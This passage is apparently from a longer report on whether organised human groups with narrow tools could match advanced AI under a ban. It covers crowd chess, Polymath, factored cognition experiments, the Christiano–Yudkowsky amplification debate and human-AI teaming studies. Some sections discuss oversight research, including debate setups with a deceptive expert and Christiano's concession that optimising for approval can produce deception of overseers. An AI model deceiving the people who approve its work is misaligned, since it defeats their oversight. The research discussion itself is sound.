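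These figures compare a pair with its average member, who is much easier to beat than its better member. A rough calculation shows how well the pairs used what they knew. If two people each solve 48 per cent of the puzzles independently, about 73 per cent will be solved by at least one of them, and the pairs came close to that. For the geography test, the same calculation gives about 92 per cent, but the pairs scored only 75 per cent. The calculation treats all questions as equally hard, so both estimates are probably too high.

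A likely explanation is that people can check an answer to the puzzle. Someone who hears that the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05 will usually see that this is right, because together they cost $1.10. But if two people disagree about which of two states has the larger population, neither can settle it by thinking harder, so the more confident one may win. A group therefore gets more from its best member when it can test an idea, as the institute's chemists can.

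### Two crowds and two chess champions

Chess crowds are much larger than the groups psychologists study, and their opponents give a clear standard of comparison. Garry Kasparov beat an online crowd in 1999, but in 2025 another crowd drew with Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in the world.

| | Kasparov against the World, 1999 | Carlsen against the World, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the crowd | More than 50,000 | More than 143,000 |
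| How the crowd chose a move | The move with the most votes won, after advice from four young analysts and discussion on a forum | The move with the most votes won, after advice from five coaches and discussion on a forum |
| Type of chess | Ordinary | Freestyle, in which the back-row pieces start in random positions |
| Length | 62 moves in four months | 32 moves in six weeks |
| Result | Kasparov won | Draw |

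Microsoft, which hosted the 1999 game, recruited teenagers to advise the crowd. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), the idea apparently came from Kasparov. Irina Krush, who was 15, became the most important of these advisers. On the tenth move she found a new continuation that surprised Kasparov, and from then until the fiftieth move the crowd followed her recommendation every time. She kept a branching record of the lines suggested on the forum and the replies that refuted them, so volunteers did not have to repeat one another's work. Stronger players, including a group of Russian grandmasters, sent her their ideas.

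In effect, a few dozen serious analysts worked out the moves, and tens of thousands of other people learned whom to trust. Together they were much more like Condorcet's group with unequal votes than his 101 equal voters. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. More than half of the voters eventually chose to resign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chess Team Quits Kasparov Internet Game*.

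Carlsen's opponents nearly lost early. On the fifth move, 35 per cent of the votes went to a move that would have given away a piece. The move fell short by only 700 votes, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*. The crowd cast 508,000 votes during the game, or about 16,000 a move, so only one player in nine voted on a typical move. One of the coaches said the discussion became more organised as the game went on. The crowd began to look for blunders it might make and to agree in advance on replies to Carlsen's likely moves. After that it played solidly and exchanged pieces until it could force a draw.

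The 1999 and 2025 games don't show that crowds improved, or that 143,000 people are better than 50,000, because the rules differed and two games are too few. Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000 in 2024 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*), and Carlsen beat a crowd of Norwegians in 2014. By 2025 anybody with a phone could consult a program much stronger than Carlsen, and the result doesn't show how many people did.

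Still, hardly anyone in the 2025 crowd could have drawn with Carlsen on their own. Organised crowds can evidently play far better than their typical member, and perhaps better than their best one. But none of these crowds beat the champion, and they needed a day or more for each move. Their public forums also let an opponent read their plans, which would be a serious weakness for a group planning something illegal.

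### Polymath and the people who did the work

Mathematics should suit crowds better than chess does, because people can check a proof and no opponent is waiting to reply. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a mathematical problem together in public. He called the experiment Polymath.

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns something like noughts and crosses in many dimensions. On a board three squares wide, any set containing a fixed share of the squares, however small, must include a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians had proved this in 1991 using difficult methods from another field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof. After 37 days, in which 27 people posted about 800 substantial comments, he announced that they had probably found one, and the proof turned out to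 be correct.

Anyone could join, but perhaps half a dozen people did most of the work. They included Gowers and Terence Tao, who had both won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The project is good evidence that an open discussion can help excellent mathematicians find and correct ideas quickly, but much weaker evidence that a crowd of ordinary mathematicians can do what an excellent one cannot.

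The volunteers in a later Polymath project were extremely good at improving a method once they had one, but individuals found both of the methods that mattered most. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers no more than 70 million apart. Nobody had proved this for any fixed distance before. Polymath volunteers improved his argument and reduced the distance to 4,680 within months. James Maynard then found a different method that reduced it to 600, and Tao independently discovered much the same method. A second round of Polymath reduced it to 246.

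### Why groups cannot simply keep growing

If a few people do most of the work even in a project open to everyone, recruiting more of them seems an obvious answer. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why this often fails. He warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and everybody has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of *n* people contains

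*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

pairs. That is 10 pairs for five people, 1,225 for 50, and nearly 12.5 million for the institute's 5,000.

If every pair has to talk, the time spent talking rises quickly as the group grows. Suppose each person works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that talking to each colleague. A group of 40 then has about as much time left for other work as 20 people who never talk to each other. That is roughly the most a group of any size can have under these assumptions. With 81 people, the conversations take up everyone's whole week.

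Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If each of the institute's managers supervised ten people, 5,000 employees would need only 4,999 links. But a message between two people at the bottom of branches that meet only at the top would have to go up four levels and down four. If each of those eight handoffs preserved 90 per cent of the relevant detail, only 43 per cent would arrive. Written rules can tell staff to send results directly to the person who needs them, but only for work that the rule-makers anticipated. Some of what an expert knows is also hard to put into words, so it may be lost in the first handoff.

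People in large groups also have less reason to work hard for the group. If 5,000 people share the rewards equally, someone whose extra effort produces $1,000 of value gets 20 cents. Managers can pay for individual results instead, but then employees may concentrate on whatever managers measure, and a department may hide problems that would make it look bad.

### A model of the best size

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, put the benefits and costs of size into a single model. They study firms that can employ people, AI systems or both, but their simplest example starts with people alone. In a firm with *m* members, output per member is

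*L* × *e*^(*φm* / (1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*y* / (1 + *m*).

*L* is the firm's competence. The next term is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off, and *φ* sets its strength. The number *y* measures how well members coordinate, so (1 + *m*)^*y* is what they gain by building on one another's work. Dividing by 1 + *m* accounts for the strain on their attention as the number of colleagues grows.

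In the model, a team can outperform an individual who is more capable than any of its members. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so Imas and colleagues calculate its competence as the harmonic mean of its average scores, 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*), which stays low if either score is low. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. A single agent that scored 4 at both would be more than twice as competent as either specialist, but less competent than the team. Imas and colleagues call this advantage "mosaic intelligence". It disappears if the agent scores above 5 at both, so a human team has it only over rivals that are moderately good at everything.

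The calculation of the best size does not involve competence at all. Taking the logarithm of output per member and setting its rate of change to zero gives

best size = *φ* / (1 − *y*) − 1.

Imas and colleagues set *φ* at 1.75. Their coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so the best group size is 6. With a score of 0.97, the best size would be about 57. As the score approaches 1, the best size grows without limit, and at 1 or above, output per member never starts to fall as the group grows.

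Good coordinators are therefore very valuable, but a firm cannot consist only of them, because in the model they score only 1 at both coding and writing. Adding one coordinator, with a coordination score of 0.97, to a team of six specialists raises the team's average coordination score to about 0.78 and its best size to seven. Total output rises from about 83 to 91, even though the newcomer hardly codes or writes.

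Imas and colleagues don't expect human organisations to reach a score of 1, because people have limited attention, lose knowledge when they hand over work and have their own careers to protect. Copies of one AI system might eventually escape these limits, partly because they can pass on their complete working state. But today's systems are also poor at working together. Teams of language models failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks in tests that Imas and colleagues cite.

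Imas and colleagues chose the model's numbers to illustrate the mechanism, did not fit them to data, and admit that the formula is "a little 'ad hoc'". Many companies employ more than 100,000 people, so the model's best size of six can't be taken literally. The model also leaves out hierarchy, which large organisations use to limit how many people have to talk to one another.

The model's best group size is the one that produces the most per person, but a dangerous group may care more about total output. At a coordination score of 0.75, a balanced group of 5,000 would produce only about 3.4 units per person, compared with 13.8 in a group of six, but about 17,000 units in total, compared with 83. A company that wasted three-quarters of its employees' potential would probably lose its business to smaller rivals. A government that wanted a weapon might accept that waste if the project needed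 a great deal of work rather than one exceptionally good idea.

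## Can hard thinking be divided among people who each see only a small part?

The institute's rule book already divides the laboratory work, but about a dozen people still see the whole job and do the thinking that connects its parts. If they could divide that thinking too, the institute might produce something dangerous that no member understood, so nobody inside would know enough to object. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described the purest version of such a group, as a way to build powerful AI out of pieces that people can trust.

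### A tree of people consulting people

Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine gives whatever answer Hugh would give if he had the machine to help him. When Hugh consults it, he is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If different people replace the copies, the process becomes a tree in which the person at the top splits a question into smaller ones, gives each to someone who sees nothing else, and combines the answers.

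CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates the idea with the question of how to invest $100,000 to do the most social good. Suppose Ana gets the question first and can't answer it in the 15 minutes she has, so she asks Ben how many deaths $100,000 worth of mosquito nets would prevent each year, and asks Carla the same about vaccines.

Ben can't answer his question directly either, so he asks three people below him what it costs to deliver a net, how many people sleep under one, and how many deaths nets prevent each year per thousand people who use them. Suppose they reply $5, two and one. Ben works out that the money would buy 20,000 nets, protect 40,000 people and prevent about 40 deaths a year. Ana compares his answer with Carla's and chooses. The person who looked up the cost of delivering a net never learned that anyone was giving money away. But Ana and Ben had to know which questions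 to ask, and they could copy the questions from charities that have asked them for years.

Such trees grow quickly. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a non-profit that spent several years studying the idea, describes a hypothetical person with 15 minutes who can delegate up to 100 tasks to equally capable assistants, each of whom also has 15 minutes and 100 assistants. With three levels below the top, the tree contains about a million tasks and 250,000 hours of work. The 5,000 people at the institute could do that in about 50 hours each if nobody had to wait for an answer, but a fourth level would take them two and a half years of full-time work.

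### What the hypothesis claims

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small questions, each answered by someone who sees only a small part of the problem. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe the hypothesis that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into sub-tasks that are self-contained, understandable and easier than the original. A sub-task is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing anything about the wider task.

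They call this a loose formulation. A stricter one needs a time limit, say 15 minutes. A question is factorable if there is a tree of questions in which each person can do their part within the limit, seeing only their own question and the answers to the questions directly below it. The final answer must also be as good as an expert could give with unlimited time to think. The hypothesis is that most hard questions are factorable.

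If the tree can be any size, dividing up anything a computer can do is nearly trivial. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought (2018), used question-answering to run an abstract computing machine that can carry out any calculation. After a person had worked through two small examples, the software could reuse those steps on every later expression, including ones that sent it into an infinite loop. But Elkins knew the machine's rules before he started. The hypothesis is interesting only when nobody has the method yet and the tree is small enough for real people to complete.

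Ordinary companies are weaker evidence than they seem that hard thinking can be divided among people who each see only a small part. As Goldhaber and Evans point out, members of most real teams know what they are working on together. An engineer who designs a car's brakes, for example, knows they are for a car.

### Ten minutes on a stranger's program

Goldhaber led a test of the idea between September and November 2018. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code. A second player, who had never seen the problem, then took over for ten minutes, and the relay continued until somebody found the answer or people stopped joining.

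The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for a combined 48 hours and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, and Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The time spent varied widely between problems, because about 15 of them never attracted more than a handful of players.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem and made substantial progress. But one line of the code was still wrong when the last player finished, even though every player could see it. Finding the mistake required understanding both the problem and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes.

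A player who commented on the post remembered opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that required no knowledge of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began labeling their notes so that others could skip the dead ends.

Goldhaber doesn't think the relay settled much, since the failures could have come from the problems, the players or the software. Ought noted at the time that some players could not have solved these problems alone either. The result is still discouraging for a group that wants to keep its members ignorant, because the work went best when someone understood enough to define a job for the next person.

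### Trees of questions and arguments

In late 2018, Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions using Mosaic, its software for arranging questions in a tree. Each session had seven to ten participants from AI research organisations and similar places. In most sessions, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and had about 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, roughly twelve times as long, so the groups finished only a few.

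Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It expected participants to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time, but doubted the sessions had reached the hardest part of the problem.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains why the organisation then switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the checking of answers. Dividing up any interesting task required extremely large trees of subtasks, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. In the new setup, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, one honest and one meant to deceive. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and whenever the experts disagreed on an answer, a new judge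 had to decide who was right in the same way.

These trees also became too large. One ran for more than two months and reached 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 people, without producing an answer. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but they mostly found tricks that suited music reviews. Ought decided that a few people would have to focus on designing the strategies. In the institute, the people who write the rule book would do this.

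The last experiment in the series gave the clearest numbers. Ought (2020) had experts make 24 true claims and 25 false ones about film reviews. The experts supported each claim with an argument divided into about four steps. Each judge saw one step, with quotations for and against it, but never the review itself. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges accepted every step.

People who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. With the divided arguments, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, so it was right 69 per cent of the time. But Ought chose the scoring rules after seeing the data. Under other reasonable rules, accuracy fell to between 55 and 59 per cent, and Ought called the method "brittle".

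One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only those quotations could easily accept the claim. The reviewer meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell this from hints scattered through it, but no short quotation contained enough of them to correct the mistake.

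Requiring every step to be right becomes very demanding in a large tree. If people get each of *m* steps right with probability *q*, independently, the chance that all the steps are right is

*q*^*m*.

If people get each step right 90 per cent of the time, they get four steps all right 66 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting 10,000 steps all right, they could make only about one mistake in 95,000 steps. By Condorcet's formula, 19 independent voters on each step would achieve that accuracy if each were right 90 per cent of the time. But Ought's judges shared a bias, which extra judges would not have corrected. They tended to believe what they read, and their average judgement was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the claim was false.

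Ought stopped these experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build software for forecasters. In a comment on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), the computer scientist Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-up. Nobody in the thread replied. Ought's groups were tiny compared with those in the proposal, so their failures don't refute the hypothesis, but nobody has shown that it holds for a hard problem.

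### Can ordinary thinkers add up to a great one?

Christiano's full plan is to train an AI to imitate what a person does in a short time, connect many copies of it in a tree, train a new AI to imitate the whole tree, and repeat. He calls the step that makes the system more capable "capability amplification". In 2018 MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, published his objections to the plan with Christiano's replies.

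Yudkowsky asks how a tree of limited people could have an idea that is beyond all of them. In his example, the workers know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and must stop at the end of that day. He challenges Christiano to explain how they would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without computing its huge table of second derivatives. He picked this method because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone without calculus to use it. As far as he can see, the workers could invent it only by following the instructions of a much more intelligent program without understanding it. He isn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

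A forum post by Raemon, *Draft/WIP*, offers a working hypothesis for why this might be so. People make a new concept by combining old ones, and may have to hold all of them in mind at once. Working memory holds perhaps four to seven items, and a whiteboard adds a few more. If Raemon is right, five people who each know one part of an idea can't have the idea until one of them learns the other four parts. People can get around the limit by learning to treat a complicated idea as a single item, as a mathematician does with "derivative", but that takes more study than a worker with 15 minutes has time for.

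Christiano replies that amplification can never do better than letting one person think for as long as they like, but that even people with little time would eventually arrive at good enough answers. He thinks the dispute is about how far people can divide cognitive work, and wants to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky predict different results. Ought's experiments were a start, but none required a new concept, so they do little to address Yudkowsky's challenge.

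A real institute could avoid the challenge by dropping the time limit. Its staff can study for years, read one another's reports and remember past mistakes. But whatever helps them have better ideas also helps them work out what they are making, which is a problem for a director who wants to hide the purpose from them.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss speed, both have in mind a race against developers of less careful AI. Yudkowsky would accept a system 20 times slower than its rivals but not a million times slower, while Christiano thinks that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make his plan fail. If a ban works, that race is over, and a twelvefold slowdown like the one in Ought's reading tests matters much less.

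### Whose aims would the tree pursue?

Yudkowsky's other main objection is that people can't control a plan they don't understand. He borrows from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who speaks only English and answers letters in Chinese by following a rule book. His replies make sense, but he understands none of them, so he can't use them to say what he would like for dinner. Yudkowsky thinks a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" of good people who pass messages without seeing the whole would have the same problem. Even if they were free to break the rules, their decency couldn't influence the plan because they wouldn't know when to break them.

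Dai's worry applies even if the people understand. In 2018 he argued that human values may fail in situations very unlike those in which people formed them, as a machine-learning system can give absurd answers to unfamiliar inputs. Clever arguments might also corrupt those values. A commenter on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, who mentions Dai's views, thinks that most people who gained enormous power would accidentally destroy themselves, and he would not have trusted himself with it five years earlier. If he is right, a tree that faithfully enlarges a person's abilities would make their mistakes larger too.

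Christiano does not claim that good parts always make a good whole. He thinks harm comes from particular kinds of optimisation, which the tree's builders must avoid each time they make it more capable. If its members search for whatever wins approval, they may find something that deceives the people who approve it, and he concedes that this would leave him with the problem he started with. He would also have a more capable system check each weaker one, with access to the weaker one's reasoning. He calls these problems hard but sees no reason yet for extreme pessimism.

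The institute could make the mistake he describes without any AI, for example by promoting whichever department its clients rate most highly. As in Christiano's proposal, people send their questions and answers in plain language, which is a safeguard because an inspector who collected all the messages could reconstruct a plan that no employee knew. This would work only if the employees kept to official channels, and people in real bureaucracies also gossip, flatter their superiors and protect their departments.

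### When people are the computer

Yudkowsky suspects that a tree of ordinary people could reach superhuman results only by running a program that none of them understood. People can run programs by hand. In 1952 Alan Turing played a game of chess by working through a program's rules on paper, because no computer available to him could run it. He lost the game, and each move took him about half an hour.

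The philosopher Ned Block took the idea much further in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). He imagined the people of China, about a billion at the time, simulating a human mind for an hour. Each person carries a two-way radio and follows a simple rule about which signals to send in response to the signals they receive. Block doubted that the nation would feel anything, and he used the example to challenge the view that anything whose parts interact in the right way has a mind. A ban is meant to limit capabilities, and arithmetic is a better way than philosophy to work out what the nation could do.

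Take a small language model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. To produce one word-piece (a short word or part of a longer one), it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so it needs about 2 × 10⁹ operations. If a million people each do one operation every ten seconds, they do 100,000 a second together, and one word-piece takes them

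2 × 10⁹ / 10⁵ = 20,000 seconds,

or about five and a half hours. A reply of 100 words, roughly 130 word-pieces, would take a month without sleep. The institute's 5,000 specialists would need 46 days for a single word-piece. These figures assume that nobody makes a mistake and that passing the numbers around takes no time.

Training would take far longer. If all eight billion people on Earth worked at the same rate, they would do 8 × 10⁸ operations a second. The draft treaty would prohibit a training run at 10²⁴ operations, which would take them about 40 million years. A single H100 chip does around 10¹⁵ operations a second, more than a million times as many as all of those people together.

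Nobody will evade a ban by running a modern model by hand. A dangerous program might exist that needs millions of times less computation than today's models, but anyone who found it would run it on a laptop rather than by hand.

The calculation has people do arithmetic, which they do extremely badly, so it does not limit what they can achieve by organising their judgement. The researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that a computer would probably need no more than 10¹⁵ operations a second to match the human brain at its tasks, though he was very uncertain. On that estimate, a person doing sums by hand performs about a ten-thousand-trillionth of the computation that the same brain does when it recognises a face or follows an argument. A biochemist may need only ten seconds to pick out the protein on a list that will probably fall apart, and the calculation allows the same ten seconds for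 a single multiplication.

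## What do narrow tools add to a group of people?

The institute still has computers and narrow tools, so nobody there would do arithmetic by hand. These tools can speed up a step in the work, let people do a step they couldn't do without tools, or carry information between people.

A circuit simulator mostly saves time. An engineer could learn the same things by building the sensor board and testing it, but that might take a week instead of an hour.

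A structure predictor works out a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, which nobody can do by hand. Biologists can measure the shape in a laboratory, but only after they have made the protein. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could be arranged in only three ways, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes, far too many for 5,000 people to check. The predictor avoids this search by using patterns from proteins that biologists have already measured. The drafters of a ban should worry more about tools like this than about tools that only speed up work, because a rich and patient group can do that work without them.

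Other tools save people from having to talk to each other. Kehler, Page and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence*, propose that software should collect and organise what a group knows. One of their methods asks people to compare options two at a time. Suppose ten biochemists compare three enzymes. Seven prefer A to B, eight prefer B to C, and six prefer A to C. A program can give each enzyme a score so that the chance of someone preferring A to B is

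*a* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the scores of A and B. The scores that fit these votes best are about 0.47 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.17 for C. With hundreds of enzymes, each biochemist could compare a few pairs and the program would still produce a single ranking, without any of the 12.5 million possible conversations among the staff. But the ranking doesn't include anyone's reasons, and it repeats any mistake that most of the biochemists share. The paper is a proposal, so it doesn't show how much a real group would gain.

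### The slowest step

Amdahl's formula for extra processors also works for tools. If a tool makes a share *a* of a project *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a* / *k*).

Suppose a project takes 1,000 days, and tools make 80 per cent of the work 100 times faster. That part shrinks from 800 days to eight, but people still need 200 days for the rest, so the project takes 208 days and is only about 4.8 times faster overall. Even with infinitely fast tools, it would still take 200 days.

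Now suppose somebody invents a tool that makes the remaining fifth 100 times faster too.

| Tools the group has | Length of the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 days | 1 |
| Only the tools for the 800-day part | 208 days | 4.8 |
| Only the tool for the 200-day part | 802 days | 1.25 |
| Both | 10 days | 100 |

The new tool saves 198 days whether or not the group has the others. That is a modest improvement for a group with no other tools, but a group that has already automated everything else goes from finishing fewer than two projects a year to finishing 36. A licensing office that tested the new tool by itself would see only the modest improvement, so a rule that assesses each tool separately could miss a very large increase in what the group can do.

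But the last fifth is usually the hardest part to automate, which is why people still do it. It may involve deciding what the client really wants or noticing that a result makes no sense. Some of it may be waiting for physical processes. Designing cells faster doesn't make them grow faster, and that would also slow down a superintelligence.

### Two amateurs and three computers

Chess players have tested for decades how much people can add to a program. In June 2005 the Playchess website held a "freestyle" tournament, in which contestants could use any help they liked, including computers. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1685 and 1398, as ChessBase reported in *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster, who also had computers and a strong human colleague. Some grandmasters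 in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points above the amateurs. Without computers, a player that far behind would expect to score about one point in 317 games.

The pair described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers and relied mainly on two programs, Shredder and Fritz. They usually picked up to three possible moves and divided them up to explore. When either found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the programs' evaluations. They knew which kinds of position each program misjudged, and Stephen had practised one of their openings in hundreds of games. They also overruled the programs. In the decisive game, nearly every program recommended a pawn move, but they moved their queen to hinder the only plan they thought made sense for their opponent.

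Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer* concluded that weak players with a good process could beat strong players with a worse one, even when both had machines. This is encouraging for the institute, whose rule book is a process of that kind. But the conclusion rests on only one tournament, and the ZackS entry finished 54th out of 112 in the main event of June 2007.

By then the programs had become much stronger. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that a program running on 32 processors won that 2007 event with nobody choosing its moves. About half the contestants let their programs play automatically, including five of the ten who qualified for the final. None of the grandmasters qualified. People could still make a difference when they had time to prepare. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that a married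 couple, one of whom had written a leading chess program, won the final a few weeks later, while the 32-processor machine came sixth.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan later compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments with about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. He judged the moves with a stronger program from 2013. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that matched its choices most often, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers' mistakes. The human advantage was therefore small and depended on the measure, even near its peak.

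It has since almost disappeared. People first chose the moves themselves, then chose between programs that disagreed, and then mostly prepared openings. Now a program can also choose between programs. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines up to ten versions of the chess program AlphaZero and switches to another when one gets stuck. TechSpot puts the rating of Stockfish, a leading program, nearly 800 points above Carlsen's best. If the two rating scales were comparable, he could expect to score about one point in 100 games against it.

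Like Go, chess is unusually easy to automate, and people will probably remain useful for longer in work that has no clear winner. But only two years after the amateurs' victory, a program could win the main event without human help.

### Foldit and the programs that followed it

In protein research, which is closer to the institute's work, people first helped a program do something that neither could do alone. In 2008 researchers at the University of Washington released Foldit, a computer game in which players bend a protein on screen. The program scores each shape by estimating its energy, because proteins usually settle into a shape with low energy.

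In 2011 Firas Khatib and colleagues reported that Foldit players had helped to solve the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus, which biologists had been trying to solve for more than ten years. The biologists had X-ray measurements, but these contain only part of the information needed to work out a structure. To recover the rest, they needed a fairly accurate model, and no automated method had produced one. In the three weeks the players had, members of one team took turns improving each other's models and produced one good enough for the biologists to finish the structure within days.

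The players also automated their own work by writing small programs, called recipes, that repeated useful sequences of moves. In three and a half months, 721 players ran 5,488 different recipes. One popular recipe closely resembled a method that professional scientists had developed but not yet published.

People no longer need a crowd to find most protein shapes. In a blind test in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. By 2022 anyone could look up its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold can't be fairly compared with the crowd on the monkey virus protein, because the public archive it learned from included the solved structure.

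Foldit players moved on to designing proteins that don't exist in nature. In a 2019 study, scientists tested 146 of the players' designs, and 56 folded into stable shapes. Programs have since become good at this too. People still have to decide what a protein should do and find out whether it works. In medicine that takes years, mostly because trials in patients are slow, so new drugs have arrived far more slowly than the new predictions.

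### When people make a tool less accurate

Chess and Foldit are famous partly because combining people with tools worked. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for a more typical result in 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They gave 370 measurements of how people, AI and the two together performed on the same task.

Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences in average performance in standard deviations. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. If scores follow a bell curve, the average result from people with AI would beat about 41 per cent of the results from whichever was better alone.

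The combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed list of options, but did better by 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The second figure could easily be chance, because it comes from only 34 measurements, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

Whether the people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. If people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their work by 0.46. If the AI was better, adding people made the result worse by 0.54. One of the studies found both effects with the same kind of participants, the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People alone classified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly, and with the AI they reached 90 per cent. But they spotted only 55 per cent of fake hotel reviews alone and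 69 per cent with the AI, which is less than the 73 per cent they would have reached by accepting its every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust the AI.

Those experiments mostly predate today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, which gave 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. A much smaller group of measurements also tested AI alone, and there the combination scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that division may not be the reason. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so errors by the agents may remain.

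The 2024 analysis is probably the better guide to a world with a ban, because it covers mostly specialised AI, while the newer one leaves out simple prediction programs. Neither analysis shows that the institute would do worse than its tools. No structure predictor can take a client's request and deliver an enzyme, and the 2024 analysis excluded tasks that either people or AI couldn't do alone, which would have ruled out Foldit. The results apply to single steps, and they suggest that the institute shouldn't let its staff overrule a tool at steps where the tool is better than they are.

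That policy would gradually make the staff a weaker safeguard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people become less vigilant after seeing many accurate outputs, and may fail to step in when an unfamiliar case comes up. A more reliable tool also gives its users less practice at catching mistakes.

### Many narrow services as one general system

The institute has five tools and splits the enzyme project into about forty sub-tasks. If it bought a tool for each sub-task, would it in effect own a general AI? Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that general capability could come from many bounded services, without any single system that behaves like a mind with its own aims. Shah (2019), in a summary with the same title, gives translation and medical diagnosis as examples of such services.

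In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop in January 2019, Drexler argues that "automated service development is general intelligence". He notes that AI systems come from research and development, which is itself a collection of tasks. If AI services can automate those tasks, they can help to develop better services, including better services for research. Eventually they could supply a new service for almost any task that someone wants done, so his argument doesn't depend on starting with a long enough list of tools.

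To break this chain, a ban would have to stop automated AI research, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to do. Without it, people at the institute would have to notice when a tool was missing and build or buy it themselves. The institute would be as general as Drexler's services, but it could add new tools only as fast as its people worked. If Drexler is right, a regulator can't judge the danger by looking for a single tool that does everything.

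Someone still has to make the services work together. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which adding more AI agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 per cent on tasks that required planning in sequence. Groups without central coordination magnified early errors up to 17 times. The agents were language models, but narrow tools have a similar weakness. If the structure predictor gets a shape wrong, the simulator and the forecaster will produce results for the wrong enzyme, however well they work, so people at the institute have to catch the error.

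### Why users want to remove the people

The pseudonymous technology writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that arrangements like the institute's won't last. He is responding to the proposal that AI should only give information, like a map program that suggests a route, and leave every action to people.

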